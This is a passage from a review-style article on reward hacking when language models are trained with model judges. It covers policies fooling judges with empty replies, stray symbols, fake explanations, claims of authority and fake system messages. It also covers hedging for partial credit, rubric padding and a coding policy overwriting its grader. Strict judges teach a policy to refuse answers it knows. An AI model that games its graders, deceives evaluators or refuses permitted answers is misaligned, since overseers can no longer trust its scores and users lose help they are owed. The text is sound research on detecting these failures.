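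By those measures, the fine-tuned judge should have given better training rewards. To check, Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions, as a measure of true reward. The two rewards stayed close for about the first 450 training steps. Then the fine-tuned judge's reward rose suddenly, and GPT-4o's fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had begun submitting either a single symbol or a long string of random characters.

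They repeated the experiment on a second set of mathematics problems and on a set of science questions. The table gives the accuracy of each run's best version, averaged over six mathematics tests in the first two rows and measured on one graduate-level science test in the third. The final column shows roughly when the fine-tuned judge's reward diverged from GPT-4o's.

| Training questions | Untrained | Rules only | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and fine-tuned judge | Rewards separated |
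|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first set | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | step 450 |
| Mathematics, second set | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | step 400 |
| Science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | step 200 |

The first row understates the damage because it reports the best version of the policy, which came before the collapse. A developer who saved only the last version would have had a much worse model.

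GPT-4o is also an imperfect measure of true reward. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted 14.6% of the empty replies they tested. If it also accepted some of the symbols and random characters the policy produced, the real gap was larger than Huang and colleagues measured.

The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of the bogus replies in Huang and colleagues' test, compared with 12.3% for the same model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples came from grading another model's attempts at mathematics problems, which probably included few single symbols or random strings.

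Huang and colleagues then tried xVerify, a *discriminative* judge, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning as a *generative* judge does. xVerify has 3 billion parameters and accepted only 0.4% of the bogus replies. When they used it in the second stage, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. At step 550, the policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 15.3% for the policy trained on rules alone.

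Huang and colleagues propose that a bogus reply can steer a judge's written reasoning, which a discriminative judge doesn't produce. This explanation is plausible, especially given the example with the brace, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. xVerify was twice the size of the fine-tuned judge and had different training data, and the paper reports one training run with it. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and has also been fine-tuned for grading, yet Huang and colleagues report no gaming in the runs that used it.

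Asking for an immediate verdict doesn't by itself stop a judge from accepting empty replies, either. When Zhao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to answer only yes or no, it accepted two-thirds of them. Their audit and Huang and colleagues' results fit better with the idea that suitable training for judging matters at least as much as whether the judge writes out its reasoning.

### The same setup can collapse or not

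A single successful run doesn't prove that a judge is safe. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained policies on MATH problems against a yes-or-no judge. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of the 10 runs collapsed, though the runs differed only in their random seed. Most of the collapsed policies settled on empty outputs within about 170 training steps, and 88% of the false positives were empty.

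Whether the policy learns to write empty replies depends partly on chance, because the process begins with a rare event. If an early group contains an empty reply that the judge accepts, the policy becomes more likely to write another. Otherwise, the policy may get better at real solutions, which leaves fewer hard questions on which an empty reply would get a large advantage. A developer who ran this experiment once would have had an even chance of not seeing the problem.

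### What differs when the policy uses tools

These experiments trained policies on questions and mathematics problems, not on multi-step tool use. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, say that training studies of verification for agents don't yet exist. Tool-R1 is therefore only an indirect comparison, and some features of its design suggest that these results might apply to it, while others suggest that they might not.

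Tool-R1's judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, may well be prone to accepting empty answers. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that acceptance of empty replies rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, was lower at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 billion and above. False positives were also more common in their tests when the judge saw the question, as Tool-R1's does. An empty answer submitted in one error-free block of code would earn the full reward of 1.6 if the judge accepted it.

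Tool-R1's policy is less likely to submit an empty answer by accident than a policy that answers in plain text, which can produce an empty reply just by stopping early. If Tool-R1's policy stops after "Thought process:", it hasn't submitted anything. To exploit the judge, it would have to write code that calls the final_answer function with an empty or meaningless string. A tool-using policy could still learn to do that, but would probably do so less often early in training.

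Tool-R1's policies nearly doubled their scores on GAIA, where an empty answer earns nothing, so they can't have collapsed in this way. Smaller effects on some questions are still possible.

### When a hedge earns more than an answer

The judges in these collapses could only accept or reject an answer. Tool-R1's judge can also give half credit, which can reward the policy for vague answers.

Suppose the policy's best guess has a probability p of being right and the judge grades it accurately. The average reward for submitting the guess is

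p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If the policy submits an answer so broad that the judge always calls it partly correct, it gets a reward of 0.5 every time. This beats a specific guess whenever the guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the guess would be right 30% of the time, hedging raises the average reward from 0.3 to 0.5. The code-execution scores don't change this, because a hedge and a guess can come with equally clean code.

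GRPO would reinforce the difference. If a group of eight attempts contains one right answer, three wrong answers and four hedges, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.89, each wrong one −1.13 and each hedge +0.38. The four definite answers average −0.38, so training favours hedging over giving a definite answer, although it still rewards the correct answer most.

In practice, the policy needs a hedge that reliably earns half credit. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 to a list containing the right answer and 0 to any other list. Listing two guesses then never beats giving the better one alone, because half their combined probability is at most the probability of the better guess. For example, if the guesses have probabilities of 30% and 25%, the list earns 0.275 on average, while the best guess alone earns 0.3. Adding a third guess with a probability of 20% raises the list's average to 0.375,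 which is more than the best guess alone earns. If the judge gave full credit to any list containing the right answer, even two guesses would beat one.

Judging errors move the break-even point. If the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are FP and FN, a definite answer earns FP + J × p on average. A sure 0.5 is better when

p < (0.5 − FP) / J

For a judge with FP = 0.10 and FN = 0.20, the threshold is 0.57, so hedging is the better choice slightly more often than with a perfect judge. If FP is 0.30 and FN is 0.10, the threshold drops to 0.33. A judge that often accepts wrong answers reduces the incentive to hedge, because a definite wrong answer has a good chance of being rewarded.

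Tool-R1's difficulty filter kept some questions that the initial policy solved only two, three or four times out of ten. On these, a hedge that reliably earned a reward of 0.5 would beat a definite answer. Hedging would hurt the score on GAIA, however, which gives no partial credit. If a guess had a 30% chance of being right, hedging instead would raise the expected training reward from 0.3 to 0.5 but lower the expected test score from 0.3 to 0.

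The incentive to hedge depends on how the judge treats vague answers. Tool-R1's instructions call for a precise answer with nothing unnecessary, so a strict judge might label "17 or 18" wrong. The large improvement on GAIA also suggests that hedging didn't become the policy's main strategy. Counting the "Partially Correct" labels during training would be a simple way to look for a smaller effect. A rise in their share without a matching rise in fully correct answers would be a warning sign.

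### Rubrics and credit for many small claims

A *rubric* extends partial credit to a list of criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause and explaining when to see a doctor. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is typically a weighted total of those decisions. This gives the policy many chances to earn credit it doesn't deserve, and it may be able to raise its score by mentioning more things instead of answering better.

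*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarize, compared a weak judge's decisions with those of a panel of stronger models. On medical questions, the weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8%. On science questions, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, so the judge erred further towards accepting.

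Those error rates are modest, but training concentrated the errors in the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit. Under the weak medical judge, the share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% as training went on.

With a stronger judge, the share of credit given wrongly showed no such trend. But when other models compared replies without the rubric, they preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge doesn't fix a badly specified rubric. A reply can satisfy every listed criterion and still be worse overall, for instance because it is long or hard to follow.

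These results show that the policy received unearned credit, but not whether it did so through padding, hedging or something else. The clearest case of padding and answer-listing described so far is MaskSearch, but its reward at the time measured word overlap and didn't come from a judge.

Other experiments in the review suggest that policies can learn to exploit a scorer's preference for certain wording. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a policy against a model that scored its reasoning steps. When they rephrased the policy's replies, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

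In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted eight known biases in rubric judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

A stronger judge doesn't always detect that a policy is gaming its reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues trained policies on open-ended tasks and used a separate "gold" judge to measure true quality. Policies gamed training judges that didn't reason, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained with a reasoning judge also fooled the gold judge, and their replies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. The gold judge's score can therefore rise along with the training reward even when the replies haven't improved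 to match.

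## Can one tell in advance which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit?

Knowing a judge's flaws isn't enough to predict which one a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model as a judge. Before fine-tuning, the model had already failed many of their tests with bogus replies, yet no policy exploited that version in their training runs. The policy that did resort to bogus replies was trained against the fine-tuned version, which graded ordinary answers more accurately.

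Tests like these measure whether a judge would accept a bogus reply, but not whether the policy ever writes that reply or whether doing so would earn more reward than solving the problem. Two 2026 studies examined those questions, one by planting flaws in a perfect checker and the other by training against real judges.

### Triggers planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer to any such sum, so they knew the true reward throughout training. The models had no tools. In some runs, the checker also accepted every reply that contained a chosen word, called the *trigger*. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model got right after 500 training steps.

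| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Both words are equally easy to write, and the checker always accepted both. The damage differed because the words had different effects on the rest of the reply. With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one reply gave the program's output as −33.054.

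In a further experiment, the "python" flaw worked only some of the time. When the checker accepted wrong "python" replies 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy never exploited the flaw and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi say this is because the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the measure described below, was too low. But Egashira and colleagues calculate that measure from true rewards, so how often the flaw works can't change it. A likelier reason is that an invented answer earns 0.5 on average when the flaw works half the time, so an honest attempt earns more once the policy gets over half its sums right. When the flaw works 80% of the time, the policy has to get over 80% right before honest attempts earn more.

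### How common a trigger is, and what comes with it

Conditional advantage is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Suppose two of four attempts at an arithmetic problem are right, so the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right attempts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. If it appears only in the two wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −1.

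To see how this interacts with frequency, Egashira and colleagues collected 10,240 replies from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of replies at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
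|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to accompany correct work spread along with it, whether or not they were common to begin with. Once nearly every reply contains the phrase, every reply earns the reward and learning stops early. A common phrase that accompanies failure is far worse. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up copying out its instructions again and again without answering. A rarer phrase of the same kind did no harm, because the policy became accurate without it. (Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as harm following the product of the two factors. In this table, though, the negative products go with both the best score and the worst.)

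The evidence on rarity is weaker than the evidence on usefulness. "Rare" and "common" phrases differ in frequency by little more than a factor of two, each phrase had only one run, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before the planned 300 steps.

The paper's other experiments also show why a judge's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide. An answer within 10% of 79.637 can be anything from 71.7 to 87.6. When Egashira and colleagues halved such a range by accepting errors on one side only, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies finished with lower accuracy, likely because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. By contrast, a checker that accepted any reply of a certain length mostly slowed learning, presumably because policies have trouble writing to an exact length.

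Whether a flaw gets exploited depends as much on the policy as on the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

### Exposure

Egashira and colleagues' main experiments used flaws that always worked. A real judge accepts some bogus replies often and others rarely, and Lyu and colleagues combined that with how often the policy writes them. GRPO can reinforce a bogus reply only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

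exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts that are this kind of reply × share of those that the judge accepts

A flaw's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards to expect from it at each training step. It is the number of attempts per step, multiplied by the share that try to exploit the flaw and the share of those that the judge accepts. One study used 256 attempts per step, eight at each of 32 problems. In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer, without giving an answer, in 2.13% of attempts. The judge accepted 61% of these claims, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. The policy wrote fake explanations of why its answer was correct in only 0.59% of attempts, and the judge accepted 90% of them, for an exposure of 1.35. The policy exploited the claims of authority first, although the judge accepted the fake explanations at a higher rate.

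The table gives this run and two others of the same design.

| Judge | Bogus reply | Share of attempts | Share accepted | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Fake explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
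| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

In the first two pairs, the policy first exploited the reply that the judge accepted less often. In the third, it first exploited the reply that it wrote less often, so neither rate alone would have predicted which reply came first in all three pairs.

### Thirty-six training runs

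To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that sometimes wrote bogus replies, but only 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's 174,760 replies to mathematics problems fell into any of the 14 kinds they studied. So before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by bogus replies. They made three versions of the policy, and each kind of bogus reply made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A kind that the judge often accepted could therefore be rare in one version and common in another.

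They trained against seven judges. The main experiment used four: the two from Huang and colleagues' puzzle, plus Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (the easiest to fool) and xVerify-0.5B (almost impossible to fool). They held back the other three, General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to check whether the predictions carried over to new judges.

Lyu and colleagues also sorted the problems into hard ones, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. They paired each of the four main judges with both sets and all three versions of the policy, for 24 runs. The other three judges graded only hard problems, for nine more runs, and three runs used a policy with no planted replies. Each run lasted 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 other problems twice. Lyu and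 colleagues counted a kind of reply as exploited once accepted wrong replies of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two tests in a row.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of reply with the highest exposure. The judge accepted that kind at the highest rate in 6 of these runs, and it was the policy's most frequent kind of bogus reply in 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

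Exposure has a smaller lead in predicting which replies the policy will exploit at all. When one exploited and one unexploited kind of reply are drawn at random from the 24 main runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the judge's acceptance rate and 84.7% for the policy's frequency. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer who measures only the judge's acceptance rate would therefore still identify most of the replies the policy will exploit, but would often be wrong about which one it exploits first.

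Exposure also roughly predicted when the gaming would start. In these runs, the step at which the first exploited reply took off was about 280 divided by its exposure, or about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. No reply with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. That threshold, taken from the four main judges, correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge in eight of the nine runs with new judges.

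The three pairs in the table above come from a stricter test. Lyu and colleagues planted only two kinds of reply, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Before training, they recorded which reply they expected the policy to exploit and the range of steps in which the gaming would probably begin. They ran each pair twice, and all six predictions were right. However, they chose clear cases. They dropped a fourth pair, meant to set exposure against the policy's frequency, because the two measures pointed to different replies in only 55% to 66% of resamples of their data. The gaming also began before the middle of the predicted range every time.

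### Why the more accurate judge was easier to exploit

Lyu and colleagues' runs reproduced the puzzle from Huang and colleagues' work. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge scored 0.979 for accuracy, compared with 0.933 for the original. But the fine-tuned judge accepted an opening brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers almost never look like either, so the accuracy score didn't reflect this difference.

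The same three versions of the policy were trained on hard problems with each judge. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. That was the only run with the original judge in which any reply's exposure exceeded 1.92.

This explains the order of the two judges better than it explains why gaming started in Huang and colleagues' runs, where nobody had planted anything. Without planting, the most exposed reply in Lyu and colleagues' setup would have had an exposure below 0.03. Extrapolating their formula to that exposure gives a start of gaming after roughly 10,000 steps, but Huang and colleagues' policy started after about 450. Their model was larger, so it may have written stray symbols more often, or rare replies may spread faster than the formula implies.

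### Why gaming started only on hard problems

All 12 cases of gaming occurred on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs matched by judge and starting policy, gaming occurred on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the bogus replies on both sets.

The difference lies in what the bogus replies compete with. Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted about 21% of all attempts at hard problems and about 64% at easy ones. By the formula given earlier for the average advantage of one kind of reply, an opening brace that the fine-tuned judge accepts 63% of the time gets

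- on hard problems: (0.63 − 0.21) / √(0.21 × 0.79) = +1.03
- on easy problems: (0.63 − 0.64) / √(0.64 × 0.36) = −0.02

On hard problems, the brace is three times as likely as an honest attempt to earn the reward, but on easy problems it is no more likely. Some replies on the easy problems did not spread, despite exposures as high as 9.4. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tried a score that replaces the judge's acceptance rate with the reply's average advantage over an honest attempt. This score ranked exploited replies above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time in the main runs, and it ranked the first exploited reply at the top in all 12.

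Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would probably not remove the effect. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted reply would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones. However, the hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that varied in the comparison.

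Tool-R1's limits on pass rates remove the most lopsided groups of answers. But when four of the 16 answers in a group are accepted, each of those four still gets an advantage of 1.73, about the same as an accepted answer gets on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems.

### Blocking one kind of reply

A developer who finds a flaw might add a rule that rejects the kind of reply that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating four runs on hard problems with one kind of reply blocked.

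In two of the three cases, the researchers blocked the reply that the judge accepted most often. The policy had originally exploited a different reply, and it exploited that one again. In the third case, they blocked the reply that the policy had originally exploited, and the policy moved to the one with the next-highest exposure.

The prediction failed in the fourth run, which also blocked the originally exploited reply. A fake system message had the highest remaining exposure, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge was accepting 26% of all the policy's attempts, so the message was rewarded hardly more often than an honest attempt and never became common. The policy instead exploited claims of authority, which ranked third in exposure. In the two runs that blocked the originally exploited reply, gaming began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

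### How far the result reaches

Lyu and colleagues tested one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, without tools, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The policy wrote bogus replies often enough to matter only because fine-tuning had taught it to. The 12 runs with gaming started from only three versions of that policy, so they provide less independent evidence than 12 separate experiments would. The method covers only the 14 kinds of bogus reply that the researchers already knew about, and a larger policy might find another.

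Exposure as measured before training also doesn't predict later takeovers, in which a second bogus reply replaces the first.

A developer could still apply the method to a tool-using policy by sampling a few thousand attempts from the untrained policy, searching the submitted answers for empty or bogus ones, and testing how often the judge accepts each kind. Nobody has yet checked whether the resulting ranking would hold for attempts that run over many steps.

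### When gaming begins with a rubric judge

Mathematics problems have a right answer, so the true reward is easy to measure. Open-ended replies are harder. To study them, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the test bed behind the eight planted biases mentioned earlier. One language model scores each reply against a rubric, and a second checks whether the reply has a particular feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

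The researchers treated the rubric score as the true reward and the bonus as a flaw of known size. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (answering medical questions), using four features, one at a time. They counted gaming as having begun once the bonus had pulled the reward clearly away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring replies.

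| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct: step | VerInstruct: odds ratio | HealthBench: step | HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words or stock phrases | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Warm or reassuring phrases | never | | 68 | 1.02 |
| A rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | never | |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor replies during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. If 10% of good replies and 20% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.44.

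Within each set of tasks, gaming began later in runs with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature of good replies spreads as a side effect of learning the task, and the policy then earns the bonus for it. This resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers that accompany correct work spread even when they are rare at first. But there are only six points, and the relation doesn't hold across the two sets. The run with the highest ratio, 1.09, began gaming at step 116, later than two HealthBench runs with lower ratios.

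The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the feature appears. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that rarity explains the two cases in which gaming never started, since few medical answers come in a rigid three-part format. That would fit with exposure playing a role.

Gaming also began earlier when the bonus was larger. With the stock phrases on HealthBench, it began at step 133 for a bonus of 0.3, step 91 for 0.5 and step 70 for 1.0. How fast it then spread depended more on how reliably the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly to include each feature, the untrained model produced the rigid format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. Most features spread to at least 40% more of the replies within 100 steps of the start, but the rigid format spread slowly at every bonus size.

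Learning these features made the policies worse. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus.

### When gaming begins in coding

*CATCH* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test bed for coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, the start of gaming in its experiments depends on how inclined the model is to game initially and on how hard it is to earn the reward honestly. The same two conditions mattered in Lyu and colleagues' own runs on a different kind of task. Gupta and Joshi describe another coding study in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying, but it later succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

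Real test suites have flaws that nobody planted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) located the false positives in the tests of MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, before any training. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sample programs per problem were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Training on those tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and the undeserved rewards didn't grow over 800 steps. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so exploiting it wouldn't have helped the policy on others, whereas an empty reply can earn a reward on thousands of questions.

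## What does a model learn from a judge that rejects correct answers?

The flaws in the last two sections all rewarded something wrong, but a judge can also withhold reward from correct answers. A policy can't raise its score by triggering that error more often, but it can learn to avoid whatever the judge rejects, and the harm depends on what it does instead.

### Rejections with and without a pattern

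Suppose a judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects 30% of the right ones, and the policy gets a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for replying "I don't know". If the rejections are random, a right answer to any question gets 0.7 on average, which is more than the reward for abstaining. If the judge instead rejects every right answer to one kind of question and no others, the policy gets more reward by abstaining on those questions. Both judges have the same error rates, and so the same J.

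Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic problems with checkers that rejected correct answers in a consistent pattern. When one checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical bracket format, the policy stopped using the format and eventually performed about as well as it did with an accurate checker. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese, and the OLMo policy found a way to fool the language detector. Both then learned to solve the problems, after a longer delay.

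These policies could present the same number differently. Egashira and colleagues argue, but did not test, that a policy can't improve in a subject where the checker rejects every answer.

### Twelve answers about former states

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) also let their policies decline to answer. They ran GRPO 814 times on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run used 750 short trivia questions to be answered from memory. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Most of the judges saw the question and the policy's answer but no reference answer, and returned a probability that the policy's answer was correct.

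When the judges accepted any answer with a probability above 0.5, they accepted many wrong ones, and the policies hardly ever abstained. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that strict must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of Llama's right answers. Judges differ only in which right answers they reject. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was 0.98.

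Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers then tested the policy on 270 other former states. Before training, it named 187 of their capitals correctly. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 states, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but for only 1% of the present-day countries whose capitals it had known.

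The GRPO formula shows how a few verdicts can do this. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the right capital and one says "I don't know". The abstention gets an advantage of −2.65 if the judge accepts the capital and +2.65 if the judge rejects it.

To check whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance removed the judge. They copied another strict judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. The table shows how many capitals the policies had been able to give correctly but then refused to give, averaged over two runs.

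| Rejected, out of twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Even with none of the twelve answers rejected, one Llama run refused 54% of the questions about capitals and the other refused 9%, so strictness on other answers causes some of the refusals. The effect of the twelve was clearer with a more lenient set of verdicts, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With that set, rejecting the twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. All three runs with the twelve rejected refused at least 79%, and none of the other three refused more than 13%.

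After training, the Llama policy could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" as it wrote its replies, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

The policies also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than their judges did. A strict judge based on the OLMo model rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively. The problem extended beyond capitals. On new questions asking which country a place is in, the Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of those that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with random rejections, which abstained about as often, refused 42%.

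### What stayed with its own question

The opposite error, accepting wrong answers, hardly spreads to new questions. Yue and Vance built a checker that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorized which ones the checker accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

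More surprisingly, accurate verdicts didn't spread much either. The researchers trained some policies with the answer key, some with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, and some with a judge that saw the reference answer. They compared each policy with a simple rule that sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and abstained where the fewest agreed. The rule abstained as often as the trained policy did. On a 0–100 scale of true reward, the policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above it.

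Training corrected some answers but made some correct ones wrong. Policies trained with the three better-informed graders gained a net 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred questions over policies trained on their own votes (described below). GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, and no grader is present when the policy answers a new question.

A feature carries over to new questions if the policy can recognize or reproduce it there. When a checker was set to reject most right answers on eight kinds of question, new questions of those kinds showed 77% to 87% of the effect seen in training. When the rejections instead fell on a random half of the questions of each kind, the figure was about 4%. Rewarding long wrong answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

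This separation depends partly on a penalty that kept the policies close to the original model. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with it.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

Former-state capitals are a small part of any general test. Llama had known only 11 of them among the 750 ordinary test questions. Refusing all 11 would lower accuracy by 1.5 points but reward by only 0.7, because each abstention earns half a point. In the experiment that moved refusals from 5% to 90%, the average reward fell by 2.7 points, from 74.1 to 71.4. That drop is larger than 0.7 points but still easy to overlook compared with the loss of nearly a whole category.

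A strict judge mostly changes which questions the policy abstains on, so the overall abstention rate isn't much help. The loss appears only when refusals are counted by kind of question. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after training with random rejections.

A moderate threshold can cause the same problem. Llama lost 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges tested at the more lenient setting, while its overall reward stayed within about a point of the result at the ordinary threshold. Losses in individual runs with those judges ranged from 10% to 68%, so a developer might see little damage in one run and a lot in the next.

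### A jury of five judges

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance had a jury of five judges vote and accepted an answer if at least three approved it. The jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did. But when they made it as strict as the individual judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the Qwen policy lost 85% of the capitals and the Llama policy 95%.

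The judges came from different companies but rejected many of the same correct answers. For 76% to 88% of each main judge's false rejections on these questions, at least two of the other three also rejected the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding for larger models, in which nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

The experiment tested only a strict jury. A looser one, which accepted as many wrong answers as a single judge at a middle setting, would have rejected only two to four of the twelve. The researchers didn't train with it. (Whether voting protects against empty answers is a separate matter, for a later section.)

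### The model's own vote as a reward

A policy might not need an outside grader if the grader's knowledge adds so little. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the reference answer. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, averaged over six combinations of model and question set (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The Qwen policies refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Llama policies refused to name 11%.

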